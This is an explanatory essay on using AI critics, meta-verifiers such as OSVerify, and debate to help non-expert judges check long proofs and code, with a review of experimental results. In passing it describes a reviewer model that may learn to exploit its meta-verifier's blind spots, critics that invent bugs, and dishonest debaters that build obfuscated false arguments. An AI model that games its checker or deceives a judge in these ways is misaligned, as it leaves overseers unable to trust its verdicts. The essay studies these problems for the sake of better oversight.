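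Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in review, so that raters comparing critiques had a specific bug to look for. The resulting critic, CriticGPT, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attributed the reviewers' lower catch rate mainly to shorter reviews, and then to missing knowledge, for example of a particular software library.

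CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also to include an invented or trivial one. People working with the critic often deleted its comments. These teams were about as thorough as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems, though still more than people working alone. The people therefore contributed mainly by removing bad complaints, which experienced programmers can do but the administrator might not be able to.

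McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of a "flawless" answer this much only 6% of the time. Some of the difference arises because the critic had picked out suspicious answers, and a confident critique might also sway a rater.

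These programs were short, and the study did not cover bugs spread over many lines, which are more like the errors in a long proof. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes a later, broader use, in which a model reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI. The model did significantly better when it could see the whole code repository instead of only the changed lines, and over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of production use, and this comes close to one, although the developers presumably understand their own code. Positive reactions also do not show which bugs the model missed.

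### Training a second model to check the critic

Training a critic to give the right verdict does not guarantee that its reasons are right. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to review mathematical proofs. The model lists the problems it finds and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. At first, the reward depended on how close this score was to an expert's. The model could correctly give a proof a 0, invent the reason and still receive the full reward.

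Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, on reviews graded by experts. It judges whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's grade. A correct score of 0 supported by an invented error now gets a reward of 1 × 0 = 0, while the same score with a real and sufficient reason gets 1 × 1 = 1.

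The average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and training had rewarded the reviewer for high ratings from the meta-verifier. The figure could have risen because the reviews became more accurate or because the reviewer learned which flaws the meta-verifier fails to catch.

Once they had both models, Shao and colleagues used them to label new proofs automatically. The reviewer examines each proof several times, and the meta-verifier votes on every review that reports a problem. If the vote confirms enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If the vote confirms none of the reported problems, the proof counts as correct. Shao and colleagues send unclear cases to experts or discard them. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training,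 and they say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

Other projects have adopted similar second-level checks. *Proof-RM* (2026) trains a proof checker using another language model to judge the checker's output. *ScalePRM* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to consider how it would check each step itself before criticizing a checker's verdicts. However, *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* found that reinforcement learning improved a checker's scores on proofs without making it better at picking solutions with correct final answers, which suggests the training often rewarded style or procedure.

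### How OSVerify turns complaints into a verdict

Nie and colleagues' system, *OSVerify*, separates searching for errors from confirming them. It splits a solution's text into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again unless it is too small to divide. The usual limit of two rounds gives up to seven overlapping views: the whole text, two halves and four quarters.

For each view, a *proposer* model lists possible errors. It always receives the full solution but focuses on the part under review. Each complaint must quote the disputed passage, say what is wrong with it and explain how the error invalidates the proof. When reviewing the whole text, the proposer also checks whether the solution omits cases or proves the wrong statement, since checking individual steps can miss these errors.

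A *validator* then receives the problem, the full solution and a single complaint. It labels the complaint *not real*, *minor* or *substantial*. The main experiments repeat this 16 times per complaint, and the share of "substantial" labels is the complaint's score. The solution's *rejection score* is its highest complaint score, because one fatal error is enough to reject a solution.

The made-up proof moves from "d and −d are not both in S" to "all members of S have the same sign". The proposer might flag this step and give the counterexample {1, −2}. It might also flag that the proof never shows S is finite, even though the theorem assumes this. If the validator marks the first objection as substantial in 15 of 16 runs and the second in 1 of 16, the rejection score is 15/16, or about 0.94. A threshold of 0.9 would then reject the proof.

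Judging a proof by its highest complaint score makes long proofs more likely to be wrongly rejected, because more text tends to attract more complaints. Judging it by its lowest step score has the same problem.

The threshold sets the balance between rejecting valid solutions and accepting invalid ones. Nie and colleagues cap the false rejection rate, for example at 5%, and then reject as many invalid solutions as they can within that cap. They call this *one-sided verification*. Accuracy would be a poor target when valid solutions are rare. If only 2% of submissions are valid, a program that rejects everything is right 98% of the time but never finds a valid solution.

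Whether a flaw counts as substantial also depends on the standard the validator receives. A missing nontrivial argument is a reason to reject an olympiad solution. For research proofs, Nie and colleagues accept expert-level sketches, so they treat a gap as minor unless there is a verified reason the proposed route fails. The administrator would have to choose between such standards, probably on the advice of someone who knows how people in the field write proofs.

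### What the separation gained

The main comparison is with *voting*, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times and the score is the share of rejections. Nie and colleagues used fairly weak models to simulate problems beyond the checker's ability. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected under a 5% cap on false rejections. In the last column, the validator had extra training.

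| Benchmark | Invalid and valid solutions | Voting | OSVerify | With trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 58 and 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (olympiad level) | 163 and 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research level) | 59 and 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Adding votes did not close the baseline's gap with OSVerify. In a separate run with the same model, going from 16 to 64 votes left the baseline's score at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval and slightly lowered it on Putnam100. OSVerify also rejected more invalid solutions when both methods were allowed to read and write the same amount of text, so its advantage does not come simply from using more computation.

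A separate test measured whether confirming errors is easier for the model than finding them. On FirstProof-Eval, gpt-oss-120b ranked a randomly chosen invalid solution as more suspicious than a valid one 68% of the time. When it judged proposed errors instead, it ranked a substantial one above an unfounded or minor one 90% of the time. However, GPT-6 Astra decided which proposed errors were substantial, so the 90% partly measures agreement with a stronger model.

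The results also depend on thresholds that Nie and colleagues chose on the evaluation set itself. They knew which test solutions were valid, so they could set each threshold to stay within the cap. The administrator does not know which new submissions are valid. FirstProof-Eval also has only 35 valid solutions, so a 5% cap allows one false rejection, and a single hard-to-read valid proof can shift the threshold considerably.

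They did test a more realistic arrangement on Putnam problems. They set the threshold on 100 other valid solutions, then applied it to the test set. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting could not meet the 5% target without accepting everything. So the advantage held within one competition. For a research field, the administrator would first need a collection of valid proofs from that field, written in roughly the same way.

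### How many expert reviews this saves

Rejecting more invalid work matters because an expert has to read whatever passes. Let *p* be the share of submissions that are valid, *T* the share of invalid ones that the system rejects, and *F* the false rejection rate. The average number of expert reviews for each valid result that gets through is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *T*) / (*p*(1 − *F*)).

The 1 is the review of the valid result, and the fraction is the number of invalid submissions that experts read for each one.

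Suppose a foundation receives 1,000 proofs, of which 20 are valid, and the system wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones, so 19 pass. At the rate measured on FirstProof-Eval, OSVerify also passes 42% of the 980 invalid proofs, or about 412. Experts then read 431 proofs to find the 19 valid ones, or about 23 proofs for each valid one. Voting passes about 628 invalid proofs, which raises the number to 34.

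| Share of submissions that are valid | No filter | Voting | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 34 | 23 |
| 10% | 10 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The filter greatly reduces the number of expert reviews when valid proofs are rare, but barely reduces it when half the proofs are valid. The formula counts reviews, not the hours they take. Invalid proofs that pass the filter probably contain subtler errors than the ones it catches, so each may take an expert longer than average to review.

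### Errors in eleven OpenAI preprints

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger commercial models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. They say that the system found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, that human experts confirmed the mistakes, and that the main conclusions survived revision.

These findings are self-reported, and the paper does not name the preprints or list the errors, so nobody else can check the findings from it. It also does not report how many other complaints the experts dismissed, which matters because a tool that raised fifty complaints per preprint would be far less useful than one that raised two.

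The outcome also shows that a theorem can be true even when its proof is wrong. An administrator who rejected every paper with a confirmed mistake would have rejected all 11, although their main conclusions could be saved. If the author, human or machine, can attempt a repair, it would be more sensible to return the paper with the specific complaint. The repaired version then needs its own review.

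In another case study, OSVerify checked candidate proofs for an AI system working on relative Langlands duality, which links several parts of number theory and geometry. Together they produced proofs of three previously open statements, which experts confirmed. Shurui Liu, one of OSVerify's creators, also wrote the mathematical papers that present these proofs, so the project had specialist knowledge available. Its success is therefore not evidence that a non-expert could have run the same review.

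### When the search finds nothing

If OSVerify finds no convincing error in a proof, the administrator has learned little about whether the proof is valid. In the foundation example, 19 of the 431 proofs that pass are valid, so passing raises a proof's chance of being valid from 2% to about 4.4%. If half of the submissions had been valid, the chance after passing would have been about 69%, mostly because it started at 50%.

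Repeating the search helps only with errors that the model sometimes catches. Suppose a model catches 70% of errors four times out of five and never catches the other 30%, because they involve mathematics beyond its ability. One search misses 44% of all errors, five independent searches miss just over 30%, and fifty would do no better. The flat voting results are consistent with such a limit. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify with gpt-5-mini rejected 85.7% of invalid solutions whether the cap on false rejections was 0%, 5% or 10%, so allowing more false rejections did not increase the share it caught.

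Shao and colleagues had more encouraging results on competition problems. Their system kept revising its proofs until one passed all 64 checks or the system ran out of attempts. Experts later judged that it had fully solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2024 Putnam competition, and those 11 proofs had passed every check. Finding no errors is stronger evidence that a proof is correct when the checker has shown that it can find the errors typical of that kind of problem.

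Research mathematics gives less reason for confidence. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, an old problem in number theory, after human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by recent versions of Claude and GPT had missed it. An administrator who stopped after the twelfth round would have had a long review record that didn't mention the mistake.

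Published papers can contain such mistakes too. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* collects 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) reports that a condition in a published proof was too weak for a later step, which needed one quantity to be at least 400 times larger than the text required. The final conclusion still held, but the error was found only when the proof was translated into a formal language.

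A model may also report no errors because it can detect a problem but not explain it. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models recognized flawed answers with how well they could state the flaws, and found no clear sign that the gap narrowed in larger models. So besides asking for a list of errors, the administrator should ask separately whether the proof is valid. If the model answers "no" without naming an error, that is a reason to keep looking but not enough to reject the proof.

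## Holding a debate before a judge without expertise

A critic model may dispute step 112 while the model that wrote the proof defends it. If the administrator cannot tell which is right by reading the proof, the two models can debate the step. Each then has a reason to expose weak points in the other's case. The administrator has to follow only the dispute, which may be much easier than following the proof.

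*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) states that debate relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Whether this is true depends on the subject, what the judge can check, and the rules of the debate.

### The rules of a debate

The organizer first decides whether to assign sides or let the critic choose one. With *assigned sides*, one model must defend the proof and the other must attack it, regardless of what they think of it. The administrator will then hear objections even to a flawless proof and has to recognize that they are unfounded. With *chosen sides*, the critic reads the proof and may agree with it. This spares the administrator some invented objections, but if the critic overlooks an error, it sides with the author and nobody disputes the proof. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal let the critic choose in *Debate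 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

Debaters can write at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, or they can alternate. Alternating lets each answer the other's latest point, but one of them gets the last word. Carro and colleagues had both sides write at once because earlier research suggested that judges may favor the second speaker. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous opening statements and alternated after that. They also hid each speech until both were finished, because the debater with the wrong answer often took longer and the delay would have revealed which one it was.

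The number of rounds can be fixed, as in the three-round debates of Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Michael and colleagues instead let the judge decide when to stop, and scored the judge with the formula

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. A judge who asks for two more rounds and then gives the correct answer 80% scores about −0.42, but one who gives it only 20% scores about −2.42. The formula punishes confident mistakes and makes every extra round cost something.

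Length limits stop a debater from winning just by writing more, which matters with model judges because they tend to favor longer arguments. The limits also make a critic decide where a proof is weakest, because in 150 words it can develop only one or two objections to a 200-step proof.

Some organizers let the judge ask questions between rounds, which could help a layperson who has lost track of a term. In a preliminary test with a model as the judge, Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect and dropped the option.

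| Experiments | Sides | Turns | Length | Judge can comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Assigned | Openings together, then alternating | 750 characters per turn, until the judge stops | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | Assigned | Together | Three rounds, 150 words per turn | In one version |
| Carro and colleagues | Assigned | Together | Three rounds, 100 words per turn | No |
| Elasky and colleagues | Chosen | Answer, then critique, then together | Two rounds after the critique | No |

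### What to compare a debate with

If a judge picks the right answer after 70% of debates, whether that is a good result depends on how often the judge would have been right without a debate.

Debate is usually compared with *assigned consultancy*, in which a single model defends the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always accepts its answer will be right 50% of the time, so a debate in which the judge is right 70% of the time looks like a clear gain. In *open consultancy*, the model defends the answer it thinks is right. The strongest model in Elasky and colleagues' programming tests solved about 74% of the problems, so a judge who always accepted its answer would be right about 74% of the time, and the same debate would look like a loss.

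Michael and colleagues designed assigned consultancy to represent a worst case, in which training on human approval has taught a model to defend false answers convincingly. It tests how well a judge can resist a dishonest adviser. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it is probably an easy baseline to beat because the adviser is wrong so often.

In *direct answering*, the judge answers without help. A debate that doesn't improve on this baseline hasn't helped the judge. When the judge has to rule on a finished piece of work, the equivalent baseline is to show the judge the work without arguments for or against it.

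For the administrator, direct answering means reading the proof without help, and open consultancy means asking the model that wrote it to explain why it is right. Most people would do one of these if there were no debate, so they are the fairest comparisons.

### Debates over a text the judge could not read

In the early successes, the debaters had information that the judges lacked. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies.

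Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, often because the judge could not get them to reveal the crucial evidence.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers, and judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%).

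In a similar experiment published a few months later, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. It wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that a scoring model rated most persuasive. This time, debate helped both human and model judges.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This matters for oversight because models are likely to become more persuasive. The assumption about lying predicts this result, because in a debate an opponent can use the extra skill to expose a false argument.

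Khan and colleagues started with 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. The judges were therefore not typical laypeople, and an administrator who has never judged a debate might do worse.

The bigger difficulty is that the administrator already has every line of the proof. These judges could trust the fact in a genuine quotation without any expertise, but quoting a line of a proof does not show whether that line is true.

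### Laypeople judging code and science

A group at New York University tried to test this harder case by asking people with no programming experience to judge debates about code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the program would produce. They could search the web.

One program starts with the numbers 8 and 3. It writes down the remainder when the first number is divided by 3, subtracts 3 from that number, and repeats this until the number is no longer above zero. The remainders for 8, 5 and 2 are all 2, so it writes 222. The wrong option was 22, which is 8 in base 3. The program looks much like one that converts numbers to base 3, but it subtracts where that program would divide. In the first pilot, both of the wrong verdicts after debates were on this question.

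| Pilot | Arguing model | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier programs | GPT-4-Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder programs | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Debate did slightly worse, but the researchers rightly don't count this as a negative result. They needed models that could mislead a layperson, and the high scores after consultancy show that these models mostly could not. On easy programs, the models argued badly for the wrong answer, refused to argue for it, or switched sides. One consultant defended a wrong output by appealing to the program's "abstract evaluative condition", and the judge was not fooled. On harder programs, the models defending the right answer made mistakes too.

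So the closest test of a real gap in expertise provides little evidence for or against debate. Someone who doesn't know Python needs an outside source to tell whether a debater has made up one of its rules, but the judges in this test rarely searched. When they did, some entered only the name of a variable, which is a label the programmer had made up. An administrator checking an unfamiliar theorem could easily make the same mistake, and should ask both debaters where to look.

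Carro and colleagues (October 2026) had more success with scientific and technological claims, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or lost interest in researching them. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

Of the 92 people who read a debate about the question they had to answer, 38 answered correctly before reading it and 53 (57.6%) did afterward. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four switched from right to wrong. In the consultancy group, talking to one persuasive model raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate. Of the 80 people in that group, 41 were right before the conversation and 39 after it.

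The change within the debate group is statistically significant, but 57.6% is still a low final score. Random guessing would get at least 53 of 92 questions right about 9% of the time. The group also started below 50%, which left plenty of room to improve. Debate clearly moved people toward the correct answers, but their verdicts were still too unreliable for a foundation to use in awarding prizes.

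Combining several judges helped a little. Carro and colleagues grouped the answers of people who had read the same debate into panels of three and took a majority vote. The panels were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate after reading it, which did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it). If the foundation can spare three people, it would probably do better to have them read the debate separately and vote than to have them discuss it.

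### An objection that a layperson can check

Most of the debates above concerned facts or stories. In a technical dispute, the critic also has to state its objection in a form the judge can test. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about their experiments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case in which this worked.

The task was to write a program that builds a *tree*, a set of points in which one point is at the top and every other point hangs from exactly one point above it. A point's *subtree* is that point and everything below it, and its size is the number of points it contains. Given *n* and *s*, the program must build a tree of *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or report that this is impossible.

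The author's program reported a target as too small only when *s* was less than *n*. The critic objected that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when all the other points hang directly from the top one. An administrator who knows nothing about trees cannot easily tell who is right.

But the critic also gave a small failing case, with three points and a target of 3. Three points can form only two kinds of tree. If they hang in a chain, the subtree sizes are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. If two points hang from the top one, the sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. So a total of 3 is impossible, but the program's test accepts it because 3 is not less than 3. The administrator can confirm this with two small drawings, without knowing whether the general formula is right.

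The author might reply that the task never includes such a target. That would be a fair defense, and the administrator could check it by reading the task.

An author can also use a small case to defeat a bad objection. If the critic had instead complained that the program accepts one point with a target of 1, the author could answer that a single point has a subtree of size 1, so the total is 1. The administrator can check this answer too without trusting either side.

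In the actual experiment, the judge was a language model. Without the critic, it worked through the examples supplied with the task, found the results correct and accepted the program, but none of those examples would have exposed the fault. When shown the critic's objection, the judge worked through the small case and rejected the program.

A good objection doesn't help if the judge doesn't test it. In one case, a critic pointed out that a program gave the right answers for every whole number from 1 up but failed at 0. The judge wrote in a table of checks that the program handled 0 separately, although it contained no such instruction, and confidently dismissed the objection. An administrator who reads a critique and accepts the author's reply without checking it can make the same mistake.

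### Weaker models as judges

Most recent experiments use a weaker model as the judge and let it see the whole task. In this setting, Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave little or no gain over direct answering, although it beat assigned consultancy on all nine of their tasks.

They also tested a version in which one debater chose its own answer and the other had to oppose it. Compared with open consultancy, the judge did slightly worse when the first debater chose correctly and much better when it chose wrongly. Adding an opponent is therefore worthwhile if wrong answers are common or have serious consequences.

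Later results were also mixed. Elasky and Nakasako first found no meaningful benefit from debate when GPT-5-mini argued before GPT-5-nano, or when a small Qwen model argued before a smaller one. With stronger models, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat open consultancy in three of five pairings on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A June 2026 rewrite of *When does debate help a weak judge?* adds three pairings on competition mathematics.

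They measure success with *macro-F1*, the average of two scores, one for recognizing right answers and one for recognizing wrong ones. Each score falls when the judge misses answers of that kind or mislabels other answers as that kind. If 60% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.375, because its score for recognizing wrong answers is zero.

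| Task | Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
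| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as gains over consultancy, but debate clearly beat showing the judge the answer alone in only four. The mathematics results show why the choice of comparison matters. On those problems, the judge did worse with a one-sided explanation than with the answer alone, and for the gpt-oss pair, debate only brought the judge back to the answer-alone level.

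In the three successful pairings of the original study, debate mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong answers. The false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the false rejection rate barely changed. If invalid proofs are common, a lower false acceptance rate would help the administrator most.

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the stronger Qwen pair's gain on code shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points, mostly because consultancy improved. Debate also outperformed two independent consultants run on the same problems, so its advantage does not seem to come from the extra computation alone.

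A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favors judges whose verdicts are more evenly split between "right" and "wrong", which could make debate look better than it is. The researchers calculated that this would account for about 1 point of the stronger Qwen pair's 14-point gain on code. Plain accuracy also rose in all five successful pairings, by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

The same commenter doubted that this was really debate, since a critic who is free to agree with the author is more like an additional grader. The researchers accepted that their version is not adversarial. Their experiments show that an honest critic can help a weaker judge, but not whether the judge could withstand a critic trying to win with a false objection. The administrator would face that kind of critic if the two models had learned to win debates rather than to be right.

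### When a critic helps the judge

The first of Elasky and colleagues' two conditions is that the critic must classify answers better than the judge. This differs from a more common argument for debate, which is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In all five of the original pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at solving the problems. But in the two pairings where debate failed, the weaker judge could already check answers about as well as the critic, so it had nothing to gain from the critic's arguments.

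The first condition is fairly easy to meet with a lay judge, because a person who can only guess whether a proof is valid has a lot to gain from any competent critic.

The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims. The researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the three successful pairings, it did so in 91% to 100% of the debates. With gpt-oss, the rate was 82% in consultancy but 31% in full debate, and 16% when the judge saw just the first critique. The weaker Qwen judge also checked less when a critic was present. These judges summarized what each side said and then picked a side.

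It is unclear how much the successful judges checked for themselves. Their scores were within 3 points of the critic's own, which would also happen if they simply copied its verdict. In the June version, the stronger Qwen judge's *recall*, the share of cases of a given kind that it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right but only 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The researchers conclude that the judge probably often accepted the critic's verdict without checking it, despite being told to check for itself. Some of the drop may be due to question difficulty, since critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, where judges do worse anyway.

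If judges mostly copy the critic, a debate is only as reliable as the critic. The administrator could test for this by including a few false objections to steps known to be sound and checking whether the judges accept them.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw the full debate or only the answer and the first critique. Kenton and colleagues also found that the number of turns made little difference. Once a critic has given a failing input, the judge can run it, so more argument about it is unlikely to help.

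I would be cautious about applying this to human judges. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, 25% of the wrong verdicts after debates came from judges who stopped after one round, before anyone could reply to a false claim. Those judges depended on the debaters for evidence, so another round could give them new evidence. A layperson who cannot test the first objection may also need the author's reply to learn what is wrong with it. One critique and one reply seem a sensible minimum for the administrator to require, with more rounds only if they produce something new to check.

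### Why people and models differ

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to people and to models. People improved, but the models' results varied. When the researchers gave the models no starting belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant.

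One likely reason is that the stronger models had already picked up many of the answers in training, while the people started near 50% and had far more to learn from the arguments. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the model judges had not seen the story, so they also started near 50%, and debate helped them a lot.

Carro and colleagues instructed some of the models to hold a false belief about the general topic, to make them more like misinformed people. After the debate, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who held such a belief, but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 when it was instructed to hold one. A model told to hold a false belief is therefore a poor substitute for a person who has one. The model was instructed both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough, and it may have prioritized the first instruction.

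The gap in ability between the judge and the debaters could also matter. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but can still follow them. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5, and Gemma too far behind. Carro and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, because they did not vary the gap while holding everything else constant.

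Training may also play a part. Developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly, so models may have little practice weighing two opposing arguments. Kenton and colleagues suggest training models specifically as judges.

These differences make it risky to use experiments with model judges to predict how the administrator would do. Gemma's fall could mean that debate is dangerous for any judge who cannot follow the arguments, or it could be peculiar to small models. Human judges have done better so far, but only on questions that take far less reasoning than a proof.

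### How long the arguments were

No judge in these experiments had to rule on anything like 200 dependent steps. Michael and colleagues used questions about stories, as did Khan and colleagues, and a few well-chosen quotations could often settle them. Carro and colleagues say their questions were difficult because the content was unfamiliar, not because the reasoning was long. Kenton and colleagues included school mathematics and logic exercises, but these had few steps.

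The code debates came closest to giving lay judges a chain of dependent steps, because each value in a program depends on the ones before it. But the base-3 lookalike takes only three passes to work through, and the judges saw only eight programs.

Elasky and colleagues used harder problems, whose solutions can take many steps, but their judges had to decide only whether the final answer was right. One failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong, however long the program is. In mathematics, a flawed step does not prove the answer wrong. In early trials, the researchers found that models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. A critic could correctly point out such a step and lead the judge to reject a right answer.

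A proof does not have this problem, because one bad step that nobody can repair is enough to reject it. In that respect, the administrator's question suits a debate better than the mathematics in these experiments did. But the critic still has to find the bad step among 200 and reduce it to something as simple as three points on a piece of paper, and none of the experiments here tested how often that is possible.

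## How argument length limits debate

A case with three points settled the dispute about tree sizes. A 200-step proof rarely offers such a simple case at the start, so the debaters have to lead the judge from the theorem to a claim small enough to decide. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that debaters could do this by following a single path through a huge argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a program. A reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The change's author defends the function by tracing it on that input. The reviewer disputes a single step, where the function calls a software library. The author points to the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version.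 The judge only has to look up which version is installed.

The path a debate takes through an argument can be much shorter than the argument itself. Suppose a debater presents a 200-step proof and states what has been established by step 100. The critic says which half contains the error, the debater states what holds in the middle of that half, and they repeat this until one step remains. This takes at most eight choices for 200 steps and twenty for a million. Irving and colleagues proved that debates can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if the full calculation would be astronomically long.

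The proof assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, a critic might know that the argument contains an error but not which half contains it, and would then have to guess at each of the eight choices.

### Knowing that an error exists without finding it

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people acted as debaters and judges. In these tests, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

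In a simple example, two debaters argue over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, a quick calculation that can show that a number has factors without finding them, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If the debate moves to one of the two ranges, the dishonest debater can split it again. An honest debater who could always object to the right range could factor RSA-2048, which is far beyond any known method.

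The judge can't side with the debater who says that there must be an error somewhere, because the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the primality test is reliable. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument and an opponent who claims that one of its steps is wrong but can't say which.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat a real debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that an error in the proof about the test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Their physics problems, which involved an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, worried them more. They thought that for every physics question they were studying, a debater could construct false arguments that they couldn't tell from honest ones.

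The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is. In each round, the debater picks a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and that is about 50% likely to be true if the main answer is wrong. The debater then argues for the sub-claim and uses it to support the answer. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer.

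The post gives sample arguments instead of a success rate, and its debaters were people. It is good evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but it doesn't show how often language models would run into it.

The administrator could face the same problem if the model that wrote the proof had made a single honest mistake. The critic may suspect that the theorem is false because it conflicts with another result, yet be unable to find the bad step. A small counterexample would settle the dispute without anyone finding that step, but a second long proof, showing that the theorem is false, would leave the administrator with two proofs to judge.

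#### How little the judge has to go on

If one of the 200 steps is wrong and nobody knows which, an honest critic will give each step a 99.5% chance of being right, while the author will say 100%. The judge has to tell these estimates apart by looking at individual steps, but ten steps chosen at random will all be right 95% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano found similar numbers. In one honest argument they mapped out, the largest disagreement over a final claim was between about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater on such claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

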